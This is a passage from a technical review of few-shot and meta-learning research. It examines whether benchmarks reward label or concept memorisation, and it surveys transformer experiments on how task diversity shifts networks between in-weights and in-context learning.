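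| Benchmark and method | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | New groups, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, MAML | 30.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| miniImageNet, matching network | 33.8 | 33.8 | 39.8 |
| miniImageNet, prototypical network | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |

For MAML on miniImageNet, shuffling the labels accounts for most of the improvement. A prototypical network, which gives each query the label of the nearest class average, cannot memorise labels, because renaming the classes does not change its calculation. The same is true of a matching network, which compares the query with individual support images. Both still gain about five points when the classes mix freely. Sixty-four classes make only twelve complete groups of five, so training with fixed groups covers at most 120 of the 2,016 possible pairs of classes.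 Some of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from comparing too few pairs rather than from memorising labels.

Rajendran and colleagues call this other failure learner overfitting. The network uses the support set in training, but in a way that does not carry over to new classes. One result from Yin and colleagues fits this description. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet with fixed labels, MAML scored only 21.0 per cent on training tasks before adaptation, so it had not memorised the labels. Yet it reached only 41.6 per cent on new classes, compared with 53.8 per cent with the regulariser.

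MAML's score of 98.1 per cent on Omniglot also shows that fixed labels allow memorisation but do not always cause it. Yin and colleagues had found almost complete failure on the same characters, but they used 20 classes per episode instead of five. Rajendran and colleagues also stopped training early, before the network could overfit. In their miniImageNet runs, the random starting weights determined whether the network memorised labels or failed in the other way.

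Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, found another sign of task memorisation in MAML. Its weights after adapting to different tasks become nearly identical, because the starting weights already solve all of the tasks. Penalising this similarity improved accuracy by about 36 per cent on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels.

These experiments establish that networks can memorise labels, but also that a test on new classes exposes them when they do.

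### Hidden labels

Shuffling forces a network to use the support set, but the network may need very little information from it. Huang and colleagues measured how little by hiding the support labels at test time. They trained a prototypical network with labels, as usual, then used it to embed the unlabelled support images. A clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings. It repeatedly assigns the images to a set of centres, giving each centre an equal share and keeping distances small, then moves each centre to the average of its images. The centres replace the prototypes, and each query joins the group with the nearest centre. Huang and colleagues call the combination a Centroid Network.

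The method is still given the number of classes and the number of support images in each. Because its groups have no names, the scoring program also matches them to the true classes, choosing the match that gets the most support images right. This matching helps only a little in a 5-way 5-shot episode. The algorithm has to choose, without labels, one of about 5.2 trillion ways to divide 25 images into five equal groups, and the matching then selects one of only 120 ways to name those groups. In a 1-shot episode, however, every image would be its own group and the matching would reveal all the labels, so the test is informative only with several images per class.

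The table compares Centroid Networks with prototypical networks that see the labels. All rows are 5-shot, and all but one are 5-way. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remains when the labels are hidden.

| Benchmark | Network | Labels visible (%) | Labels hidden (%) | Share remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | 4-layer | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99 |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 4-layer | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99 |
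| miniImageNet | 4-layer | 71.33 | 57.57 | 73 |
| miniImageNet | 12-layer | 80.53 | 69.86 | 82 |
| tieredImageNet | 12-layer | 84.03 | 75.36 | 86 |
| CUB (birds) | 4-layer | 75.33 | 66.13 | 83 |
| Trained on miniImageNet, tested on CUB | 4-layer | 62.52 | 47.01 | 64 |
| Trained on miniImageNet, tested on CUB | 12-layer | 61.38 | 44.62 | 59 |

On Omniglot, the labels add less than one percentage point. The network has learned from other characters what makes two drawings the same character, and the support set is needed for little more than naming the groups. Huang and colleagues conclude that a learner can memorise this kind of distinction in training and still do well on new classes. Labels add roughly nine to fourteen points on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark also made from ImageNet, so the conclusion only partly holds there.

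A harder Omniglot task suggests that a high score without labels depends on stored knowledge, and not just on natural groups of characters or objects that any reasonable method would find. Huang and colleagues tested sorting all the characters in an unfamiliar alphabet, with 20 to 47 characters at a time. A standard clustering algorithm sorted 21.7 per cent of the drawings correctly from the raw pixels and 69.4 per cent from the network's embeddings, so most of the ability to sort characters came from training. The researchers' own algorithm, which also uses the fact that the groups are equal in size, reached 86.8 per cent, so that information matters too.

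### Why labels matter more in a new domain

Labels become more valuable when the test classes come from a different domain. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) notes that only three of miniImageNet's 64 training classes are birds, and none of the three is among the 200 kinds of bird in CUB. A network trained to tell a bird from a bus is unlikely to place two species of sparrow far apart. Without labels, the clustering might sort photographs of birds by pose or background. The average of five labelled images can still give a usable prototype for each species, even if the species overlap. Hiding the labels lowers the larger network's score by 10.7 points on miniImageNet and by 16.8 points after the change of domain to CUB. For the smaller network, the drop grows only from 13.8 to 15.5 points.

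Huang and colleagues found larger gaps on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines ten image collections, including ImageNet photographs, Omniglot, aircraft, textures, fungi and traffic signs. Its episodes vary in the number of classes and examples per class. After training on ImageNet alone, a prototypical network averages about 51 per cent across the ten collections with labels and 31 per cent without them. Huang and colleagues take the large gaps as evidence that tests across domains better measure how well a method adapts to a task.

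The change of domain is probably not the whole explanation. On Meta-Dataset's ImageNet classes, which come from the domain the network trained on, hiding the labels still lowers the score by 17.7 points. On its Omniglot classes, the drop is 15.7 points even when the network trains on all the collections Meta-Dataset provides for training, compared with less than one point in the standard Omniglot test. Episodes with many classes of unequal size are harder to cluster in any domain. The results therefore support the limited claim that the standard tests, especially Omniglot, rarely require a learner to find out which kind of distinction matters.

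### Frozen features

A network could also adapt to a task by changing its features. To test whether MAML does this, Raghu and colleagues trained it normally on miniImageNet and then froze every layer except the last at test time. Accuracy fell only from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent on 5-way 1-shot tasks and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent on 5-shot tasks. The last layer has to change because it connects features to labels, and the labels change with every episode.

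Measurements inside the network gave the same result. Raghu and colleagues scored the similarity of each layer's responses before and after adaptation from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The feature layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

They then simplified MAML in two stages. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the last layer, in both training and testing. NIL ("no inner loop") discards the last layer at test time and compares the embedding of each query with those of the support images, without adapting any weights. NIL scored 48.0 per cent on 1-shot miniImageNet, slightly above MAML, and 96.7 per cent on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, where MAML scored 93.7. On these benchmarks, changing the features for each task brought no clear benefit.

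Some of the accuracy does not depend on stored knowledge. Raghu and colleagues found that NIL scored 32.9 per cent on 1-shot miniImageNet with an untrained, randomly initialised network and 48.4 per cent with features from MAML training. Guessing would score 20 per cent. The untrained network therefore achieved nearly half of the trained network's above-chance accuracy, presumably because images of the same class often share simple properties such as colour.

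Scores also depend on how the network learns its features. With the same small network, Raghu and colleagues got only 39.7 per cent from features trained by ordinary classification of the 64 classes. Tian, Wang and colleagues had more success with ordinary training in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020). They trained a single network on all the training classes together, froze it and fitted a linear classifier to each support set, which outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) likewise found that a simple baseline of this type became competitive once the network was deeper. Depth may explain much of the disagreement, though the classifier fitted to the support set also differed.

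In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, the same baseline outperformed every meta-learning method when models were trained on miniImageNet and tested on CUB. It scored 65.6 per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks, compared with 62.0 for prototypical networks and 51.3 for MAML. Training on episodes seems to have prepared the meta-learning methods better for new classes similar to the training classes than for different kinds of class.

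*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) later found a similar pattern when it tested both approaches on miniImageNet and on Meta-Album, which pools 30 datasets from ten domains. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, a prototypical network scored 66.1 per cent and the simple baseline 59.4 per cent. On Meta-Album, the baseline was ahead, with 59.4 per cent to the prototypical network's 47.7. All the tests used settings tuned on miniImageNet, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage on Meta-Album. Even so, a lead on one fixed list of categories did not reliably indicate how well a method would perform on a broader range.

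Feature reuse is also not always the best strategy. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant of MAML that does the opposite of ANIL by holding the last layer fixed during adaptation, so the features have to change substantially for each task. BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test comes from a different domain. MAML may therefore rely on unchanged features partly because the test classes in the standard benchmarks closely resemble the training classes.

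### Classes defined by attributes

If training and test classes share most of their features, a fairer test would require a feature that was not useful in training. *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2020) builds such tests by replacing object classes with attributes. One of its datasets contains more than 200,000 photographs of faces, labelled for attributes such as hair colour, expression and eyeglasses. Training uses 14 attributes and testing uses 13 others. Each episode picks one or two attributes, and the learner sees equal numbers of faces that have them and faces that do not, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

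The same photograph can therefore be a positive example for one concept and a negative example for another. A smiling person without eyeglasses is positive for "smiling" but negative for "wearing eyeglasses", while a smiling person with eyeglasses is positive for both. The learner needs the support labels because the photographs alone don't show which attribute counts. Even a learner that knows every attribute of every face reaches only 91.1 per cent with five positive and five negative examples, because several attributes often fit the labels. With 20 examples it reaches 98.2 per cent.

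The table shows accuracy on faces with 20 examples on each side.

| How the network learned its features | Training attributes (%) | New attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, trained on episodes | 87.1 | 75.1 |
| Classifier for the training attributes | 88.3 | 78.9 |
| Self-supervised learning, no labels | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Self-supervised learning, then training attributes | 85.5 | 84.1 |
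| Classifier for all attributes, including the test ones | 87.9 | 89.2 |

The prototypical network loses 12 points on new attributes. These attributes are not inherently harder, since a network trained to recognise all the attributes does slightly better on the new ones than on the others. The prototypical network's training photographs could include people with new attributes such as eyeglasses, but those attributes never determined the right answer. Ren and colleagues argue that training on labels encourages a network to discard information that does not help predict those labels. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which a prototypical network had to suppress information that the test tasks needed.

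Self-supervised learning avoids this pressure. The network is given two altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar embeddings while keeping other photographs apart. Any visible detail can help, including eyeglasses. Ren and colleagues got the best results by adding a second stage of training on the labelled attributes. They attached extra layers for that stage and removed them before the test, because features taken from those layers were too specialised. This reduced the loss on new attributes to 1.4 points.

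Ren and colleagues also varied which attributes were new. For 100 random splits, they measured how well a photograph's training attributes predicted its test attributes. Labelled training helped more when this prediction was easy, as it would be for a moustache if training included beards, while self-supervised features did better when it was hard. They suspect that a random split of object classes, as in the early benchmarks, usually leaves the same attributes in training and test, which would explain why simple feature reuse works so well there. They did not measure this on miniImageNet, but the explanation fits the results from frozen features.

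This experiment gives the best support for the idea that a network stores the distinctions it trained on and loses others. The effect is only partial, however, because the prototypical network was still right three times out of four about attributes that weren't in any training label.

### Fine distinctions and pretrained networks

*Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality* (Bennequin, Tami and colleagues, 2022) kept object classes but changed which ones appear together. The usual test on tieredImageNet draws five classes at random from 160, typically a mix such as bathtub, cabbage, pizza, cardoon and schipperke (a breed of dog). Practical uses, such as identifying a circuit board among other circuit boards, require finer distinctions.

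To measure how similar the classes in a task are, they used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The distance between classes c₁ and c₂ is

D(c₁, c₂) = 2 log |a| − log |c₁| − log |c₂|,

where *a* is the most specific category that contains both, and the bars denote the number of images. If all classes are the same size and *a* spans *k* of them, this simplifies to 2 log *k*. Two classes whose only common category spans all 160 are about 10.2 apart, while two from a category of eight are about 4.2 apart. Averaging the squared distances over all pairs gives what Bennequin and colleagues call the coarsity of the task. The bathtub task has a coarsity of 85.1, the median for random selection.

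They then built a set of 5,000 tasks with a much wider range of coarsity. Six methods scored about 12 to 15 points lower on these tasks than on random ones. With one example per class, a prototypical network's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 53.1 per cent. Its accuracy rose steadily with coarsity, from 42.0 per cent on the finest quarter of the tasks to 62.9 per cent on the coarsest. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, which suggests that none was especially suited to fine distinctions.

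This result is weaker evidence about memorisation than the attribute experiment, because similar classes are harder for any learner to tell apart, including one that has memorised nothing. It does show that an average score on random tasks depends heavily on how different the classes are, and that features for distinguishing broad categories can be enough to get most of that score.

For their second benchmark, Bennequin and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on 1,604 classes of fungi that are not in ImageNet. On 5-way tasks, a prototypical classifier scored 37.6 per cent with one example per class and 60.5 per cent with five. On 100-way tasks, the best method scored 9.8 per cent with one example and 19.6 per cent with five. Bennequin and colleagues call the 100-way results a dramatic failure, which is fair for practical use. But guessing would score 1 per cent,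 so features learned from everyday objects still carried over to fungi to some extent.

Pretraining also changes which classes are new to a network. The classes of miniImageNet all come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection has already seen the test classes, possibly with their labels. Separating the training and test classes, which exposed stored labels in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, then no longer ensures that the test classes are new. The fungi benchmark allows any training data that does not overlap with the test set. Overlap is easy to check for a network trained on ImageNet, but much harder for one trained on billions of web images.

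### Is feature reuse memorisation?

Defenders of the standard benchmarks can accept nearly all these findings and still reject the word "memorisation". The benchmarks train on some classes and test on others to see what transfers, and features do. A network that had only stored answers would score at chance on new classes, as MAML nearly did with fixed labels. But features learned from cars and dogs help with fungi, and features learned from hair colour help with eyeglasses.

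This defence seems right about features. The results of Raghu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues and *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* are evidence of feature reuse, and calling that memorisation would make the term cover almost all learning from experience. The fine-grained tests of Bennequin and colleagues show the limits of reused features, but they don't show that a network has stored anything it should have inferred. Yin, Rajendran, Pan and their colleagues demonstrated memorisation in the strict sense, but only after removing the shuffling used to prevent it in standard image benchmarks.

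Fixed-category benchmarks are harder to defend against the charge that learners memorise the kind of distinction they have to make. Huang and colleagues showed that a learner can do almost perfectly on Omniglot without the support labels, and Ren and colleagues showed that accuracy drops when the task depends on a distinction that training never rewarded. A high Omniglot score is therefore evidence that the learner has good features for telling characters apart, but almost no evidence that it can work out from examples what kind of concept it faces. The charge holds only partly for miniImageNet, because the support labels still add about ten points or more to accuracy.

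The attribute tests come closer to what the critics want, but their concepts are only single attributes or pairs joined by "and", which a classifier can handle by weighting a few existing features. None of these altered benchmarks includes a rule such as "smiling or wearing eyeglasses, but not both", where averaging the examples' features fails and the learner would have to combine features in a new way.

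## Training experiments that vary the number of concepts

The altered benchmarks show what a network relies on after training on a fixed list of categories, but few vary the list's length. Testing whether a short list causes memorisation requires training similar networks on lists of different lengths. Several groups have done this since 2022, mostly with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items, and its response to each item can depend on all the earlier ones.

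A transformer can answer a question through in-context learning, which uses examples in the input without changing the model's weights, or through in-weights learning, which uses what training stored in the weights without help from examples in the input. If a small concept vocabulary causes memorisation, adding concepts should move a network from in-weights to in-context learning.

### From 100 characters to 12,800

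*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the handwritten characters of Omniglot. The transformer read eight characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, unlike in ordinary meta-training.

In most of the experiments, 90 per cent of the training sequences were "bursty". The query's class appeared three times among the eight examples, much as an unusual name turns up several times on one page and then disappears. A second class also appeared three times, so the network could not find the answer by copying the most common label. The remaining sequences used characters picked at random. With 1,600 classes, a random sequence includes the query's class only about once in 200 cases, so the network almost always has to rely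 on what it learned earlier in training.

In a bursty sequence, the network can get the right answer either by recalling the label or by copying it from a matching example, so Chan and colleagues needed separate tests to see which strategy a network had adopted. Their test of in-context learning used two characters that the network had never seen, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. They compared only the network's scores for those two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. Their test of in-weights learning used training characters with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the examples. Guessing among the 1,600 labels would be right one time in 1,600.

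In-context learning improved as the number of training classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and in-weights learning declined. When Chan and colleagues compared networks at equal numbers of exposures per class, the one trained on 1,600 classes was still much slower to store the labels. This suggests that the decline was not only due to a network seeing each class less often when there are more of them.

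Rotating and mirroring Omniglot's images increased the number of classes to 12,800, and in-context learning improved again. Altered copies of the training characters were kept out of the test. This improvement is harder to interpret because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so identical images carry different labels. That by itself makes memorised labels less reliable.

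Chan and colleagues tested that effect separately by giving each class several possible labels and keeping the label constant within a sequence. This setup, halfway between fixed and shuffled labels, also strengthened in-context learning, as did variation within a class. Networks that saw 20 people's drawings of each character relied more on context than networks that saw only one drawing of each, although the varied drawings made the problem harder. The variation apparently interfered more with storing a label than with finding a match among the examples.

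In-context learning required bursty sequences as well as a large number of classes, and it depended on the type of network. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with 1,600 classes and as many parameters as the transformer.

All these networks saw every class equally often, and they tended to have one ability at the expense of the other. Words in a language are much less evenly distributed. In a Zipfian distribution, the class of rank *x* appears with a probability proportional to 1/xᵃ, so a larger exponent *a* concentrates the data on fewer classes. With 12,800 classes and an exponent of 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29 per cent of the data. A network trained on this data stored the labels of those ten classes and could still learn new classes from context. With an exponent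 of 0, which makes all classes equally common, a network learned only from context. With an exponent of 3, three classes made up 97 per cent of the data and networks lost the ability to learn from context. English words roughly follow an exponent of 1, which may help explain why language models have both abilities. Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may differ in other training set-ups.

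These results support the critics on one point, that a network trained with fixed labels relies more on stored answers when there are fewer classes. But the stored answers here are labels, and the standard few-shot benchmarks shuffle the labels, which already prevents a network from memorising them. The finding applies more directly to models that learn from ordinary text, where most words keep roughly the same meaning from page to page.

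### Regression with a limited list of tasks

A network could also store whole concepts and use the examples only to decide which stored concept applies. Shuffling labels does not prevent this. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this strategy in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using linear functions, for which they could calculate what an ideal learner would predict.

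Each of their tasks is a list of eight numbers, **w**, which turns an input **x** of eight numbers into an output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

The noise has variance σ² = 0.25. Before training, the experimenters draw *M* such lists from a bell-shaped distribution, each defining one task, and keep them fixed. Each training sequence uses one of the *M* tasks with 16 new inputs and their outputs, and the transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. The test tasks are new draws from the same continuous distribution, so they practically never match a training task.

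An ideal learner that knows the *M* training tasks, and assumes there are no others, estimates **w** as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²).

The sum inside the exponential is the total squared error of stored task *i* on the examples so far. With σ² = 0.25, each unit of squared error makes a task about 7.4 times less likely. Raventós and colleagues call this stored-task average dMMSE. Its prior is narrow, like that of the weak oracle in *CURI*.

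An ideal learner with the wide prior, which covers every possible task, uses ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The ridge regression formula doesn't use the training tasks. It gives the numbers that best fit the examples, with a slight pull towards zero that matters less as examples accumulate.

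Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and training contained only the slopes 1 and −1. The true slope is 0.5, and the examples are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The squared errors add up to 1.25 for the slope 1 and 11.25 for the slope −1, so the stored-task average gives the slope 1 about 500 million times more weight, and its estimate is 1. Ridge regression gives 2.5 ÷ 5.25, or 0.48. With more examples, the ridge estimate gets closer to 0.5, while the stored-task average stays at 1.

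Trained transformers behaved like either the stored-task average or ridge regression, depending on *M*. With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, their error closely matched that of the stored-task average. They were nearly optimal on fresh inputs from the training tasks but did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved from the stored-task average towards ridge regression, and they did so at a much smaller *M* than the one at which the two formulas converge.

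### The threshold

This shift looks gradual if every network trains on the same total amount of data. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary by training networks on more sequences from the same list of tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made a network specialise further in the tasks on its list. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from doubling the batch size or doubling the number of training steps.

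In the basic runs, the network saw 256 × 500,000 = 128 million sequences. With 32,768 tasks, that is about 3,900 sequences for each, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn every task.

A large finite list was therefore enough to prepare the network for tasks from a continuous space. At the threshold, the stored-task average still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the list did not cover the space densely enough for some stored task always to be close. Raventós and colleagues also tried a blurred version of that average, which spreads each stored task into a small cloud, and the transformer beat that too. When they tested tasks halfway between two training tasks, a network trained on 2¹⁵ tasks did as well as ridge regression, but one trained on 2⁵ did not. The threshold rose only to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32, although the number of points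 needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

A benchmark's vocabulary can therefore be finite and still prevent a learner from relying on stored concepts, as long as it is large relative to what the network would otherwise store.

Training used only the *M* stored tasks, so the stored-task average has the lowest possible training error. A network that minimised that error perfectly would fail on new tasks. Above the threshold, the transformers generalised by departing from this optimum, with a higher training error than the minimum. The theory of ideal learners had neither predicted nor ruled out this outcome.

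Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process discourages the stored solution, though nobody designed it to. Two of their other results fit this idea. Weight decay lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Networks with more capacity to store tasks therefore had to be trained on more tasks before they stopped relying on the stored ones.

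The way a network learns may affect how much accuracy it loses on its training tasks as their number grows. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner whose features stay fixed with one that adapts them, on functions that depend on the input through a single weighted sum. As the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192, the gap between accuracy on training tasks and accuracy on new tasks narrowed for both learners. The learner with fixed features did worse on its training tasks, while the other mainly improved on new ones.

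### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network would learn anything other than memorisation when memorising gives a lower training error. It attributes this to a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complicated the strategy is. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, a classification task and a problem about urns of coloured balls.

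In the urn problem, the network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next colour. A memorising strategy is to infer which training urn the balls probably came from and use that urn's stored proportions. A generalising strategy is to add one to the count of every colour and use the resulting proportions. If an urn can hold eight colours and 5 of 20 draws are red, the predicted probability of red is 6/28, or 21 per cent. This rule is the same for any urn, so its length doesn't depend on the number of training urns, whereas a table of stored proportions gets longer with each one.

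Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's predictions as a mixture of the two strategies. The log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

*N* is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's error is on the training tasks. ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the program and data that each strategy needs and raising the resulting sizes to a power β. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. The memorising strategy's weight in the mixture is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)).

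The logic of the Occam bound also applies to training. Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the model uses the general rule. Evidence for the stored tasks builds up as training continues, and when there are few tasks, it soon outweighs their complexity. Adding tasks delays memorisation because it increases ΔK, by making the table longer, and usually reduces ΔL, since a dense set of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general rule.

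With only three fitted constants, the formula closely matches the networks' predictions across many combinations of training length, task count and network size. It accounts for an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the regression predictions and agrees with the classification predictions 92 per cent of the time. It also fits the finding that wider networks memorised more, since they behaved as if complexity carried a smaller penalty. However, the formula describes the balance between two strategies that Wurgaft and colleagues supplied, and they tested it on sequences from the training tasks. It does not explain how a network acquires either strategy.

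### The circuits behind the two strategies

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal workings of two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states, and a network trains on sequences from a fixed list of chains.

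They traced the two strategies to different circuits. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. If state 7 followed three of the six earlier occurrences of state 4, the circuit predicts state 7 with a probability of about one half. The memorising circuit combines all the pairs of neighbouring states into a summary that identifies the chain, then looks up that chain's transition probabilities in the weights. To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the summary from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was reading chain A. The network then made predictions that fit chain B.

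The generalising circuit appeared only when training included more than about 94 chains. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Some runs developed the circuit quickly, others never did, and few fell in between. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two circuits. Whichever starts to predict well first gains more influence over the output and receives larger updates, which leaves smaller updates for the other.

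They tested the explanation by changing how quickly the network learned to generalise or memorise. Slowing the generalising circuit's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold. Neither change altered the list of chains, so the threshold depends on training conditions as well as on the size of the vocabulary.

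### Generalisation that fades

A network that has learned to generalise may later stop doing so. Chan and colleagues observed in 2022 that some networks first used the examples and later relied on stored labels. In the regression experiments, networks below the threshold approached ridge regression early in training and then drifted towards the stored-task average. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) derive similar behaviour exactly for a much simplified transformer layer. Its error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. However, each training example in their set-up has its own task, so the amount of data increases with the number of tasks.

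Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, argue that a network uses either an answer stored in its weights or one copied from an example in its context, depending on which predicts better for a given input. The error of a stored answer falls as training provides more samples of a class, but the error from copying has a lower limit set by the number of irrelevant examples in the context. Rare classes therefore favour in-context learning until training has provided enough samples for the stored answer to predict better.

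An experiment on Omniglot used 20 common characters, which made up 90 per cent of the data, and 1,603 rare ones. In a training set of 10,000 sequences, each common character was the query about 450 times and each rare one less than once on average, and the network used the context for rare characters. With a million sequences, the average rare character was the query about 62 times, and the network had largely stopped using the context for it. The number of characters stayed the same, so the change came from the amount of data per concept.

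Chan, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, with answers such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kingston". When a prompt then stated that the person lived in an invented city, the original model always repeated the invented city, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the city it had learned in fine-tuning. The experiment is tiny, but it shows the same competition between prompt and stored answers in a real language model.

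*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) gives a theory of when fading happens. Its version of the urn problem has *D* topics in place of urns, and documents made of random words from a vocabulary of *K*. The amount of data needed to learn the rule of adding one to each count does not depend on *D*. Storing the topics becomes worthwhile once the number of training words exceeds *D* × *K*, roughly the number of probabilities that define the topics. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32, that is 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles the data a network can be trained on before it specialises. These predictions closely matched the behaviour of small transformers without any fitted constants.

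Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning inevitably fades as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's size or its training. Gibson and colleagues provide an example of such a limit. Their networks generalised first and memorised later when trained on between about 94 and 7,000 chains. The delay before memorisation grew so steeply with the number of chains that the researchers expect it to become infinite near 7,000. Beyond that point, the network apparently cannot store the chains reliably.

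| Task and network | Number of training tasks | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Regression in 8 dimensions, 8 layers | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ | More data per task starts to favour the general rule |
| Regression in 8 dimensions, 4 layers | 2¹¹ to 2¹² | More data per task starts to favour the general rule |
| Markov chains, 2 layers | about 94 | The generalising circuit starts to appear |
| Markov chains, 2 layers | about 7,000 (extrapolated) | Generalisation stops fading |

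Researchers disagree about whether the regression threshold is a permanent boundary. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long and, above the threshold, saw no drift back to the stored tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, and their formula predicts that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. Their evidence for the drift comes from the urn problem, so it doesn't directly contradict the regression runs. Their formula also allows an infinite delay if the two strategies predict almost the same thing. In practice, a delay longer than any feasible training run has the same effect as a permanent boundary.

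Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the stored solution memorisation, because the network stores the topics rather than the documents and predicts well on new documents about those topics. This description is fair, and it also fits the stored-task average, which handles new examples of a known task very well. But critics of fixed-category benchmarks object to storing concepts, and their objection applies to a learner that can only choose from a list of known topics.

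### Which tasks, as well as how many

A network would presumably learn less from thirty thousand nearly identical tasks than from thirty thousand different ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied the spread of tasks separately from their number. Each task was a linear function whose ten coefficients form a vector of length 1, so it can be treated as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A 15° cap is a small patch, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. The hardest test tasks lay near the opposite pole.

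Networks trained on small caps did well on new tasks inside the cap and poorly outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well everywhere on the sphere. With noisy outputs, this change came at about 135°. An ideal learner with a prior confined to the cap could not do equally well outside it, because it would always settle on a task inside the cap. As in the regression experiments, the networks generalised because they did not fully learn the prior implied by their training tasks.

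This leap is smaller than it may seem, because a 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of a sphere's surface in ten dimensions, where most of the surface lies near the equator. Even so, the farthest test tasks were about 55° away from any training task. The threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75 per cent of the surface, so coverage alone does not set it.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying both the spread of the training tasks and their number, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even within the training region. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only networks trained on many widely spread tasks handled both. Network depth did not change the angle at which networks began to handle both.

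*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines spread differently and reaches a similar conclusion. Its tasks come from low-dimensional slices of a larger space. Diversity lets a network generalise to regions that have zero probability in training. It also speeds up learning, because the network first learns what the tasks share and then learns their differences more quickly.

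Adding training tasks can also make a model less accurate. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer whose training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others. If the test tasks vary in the same directions, adding training tasks reduces the error. If they vary mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little, adding training tasks can increase the error, presumably because the network learns more precise expectations that are wrong for the test tasks.

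They derived a measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks, which also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of an ordinary two-layer transformer. When training tasks were scarce, concentrating them on the most important directions worked better than matching the test distribution exactly. Like the earlier result of Snell and colleagues, this counts against the principle that training and test conditions must match.

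### New tasks from a familiar family

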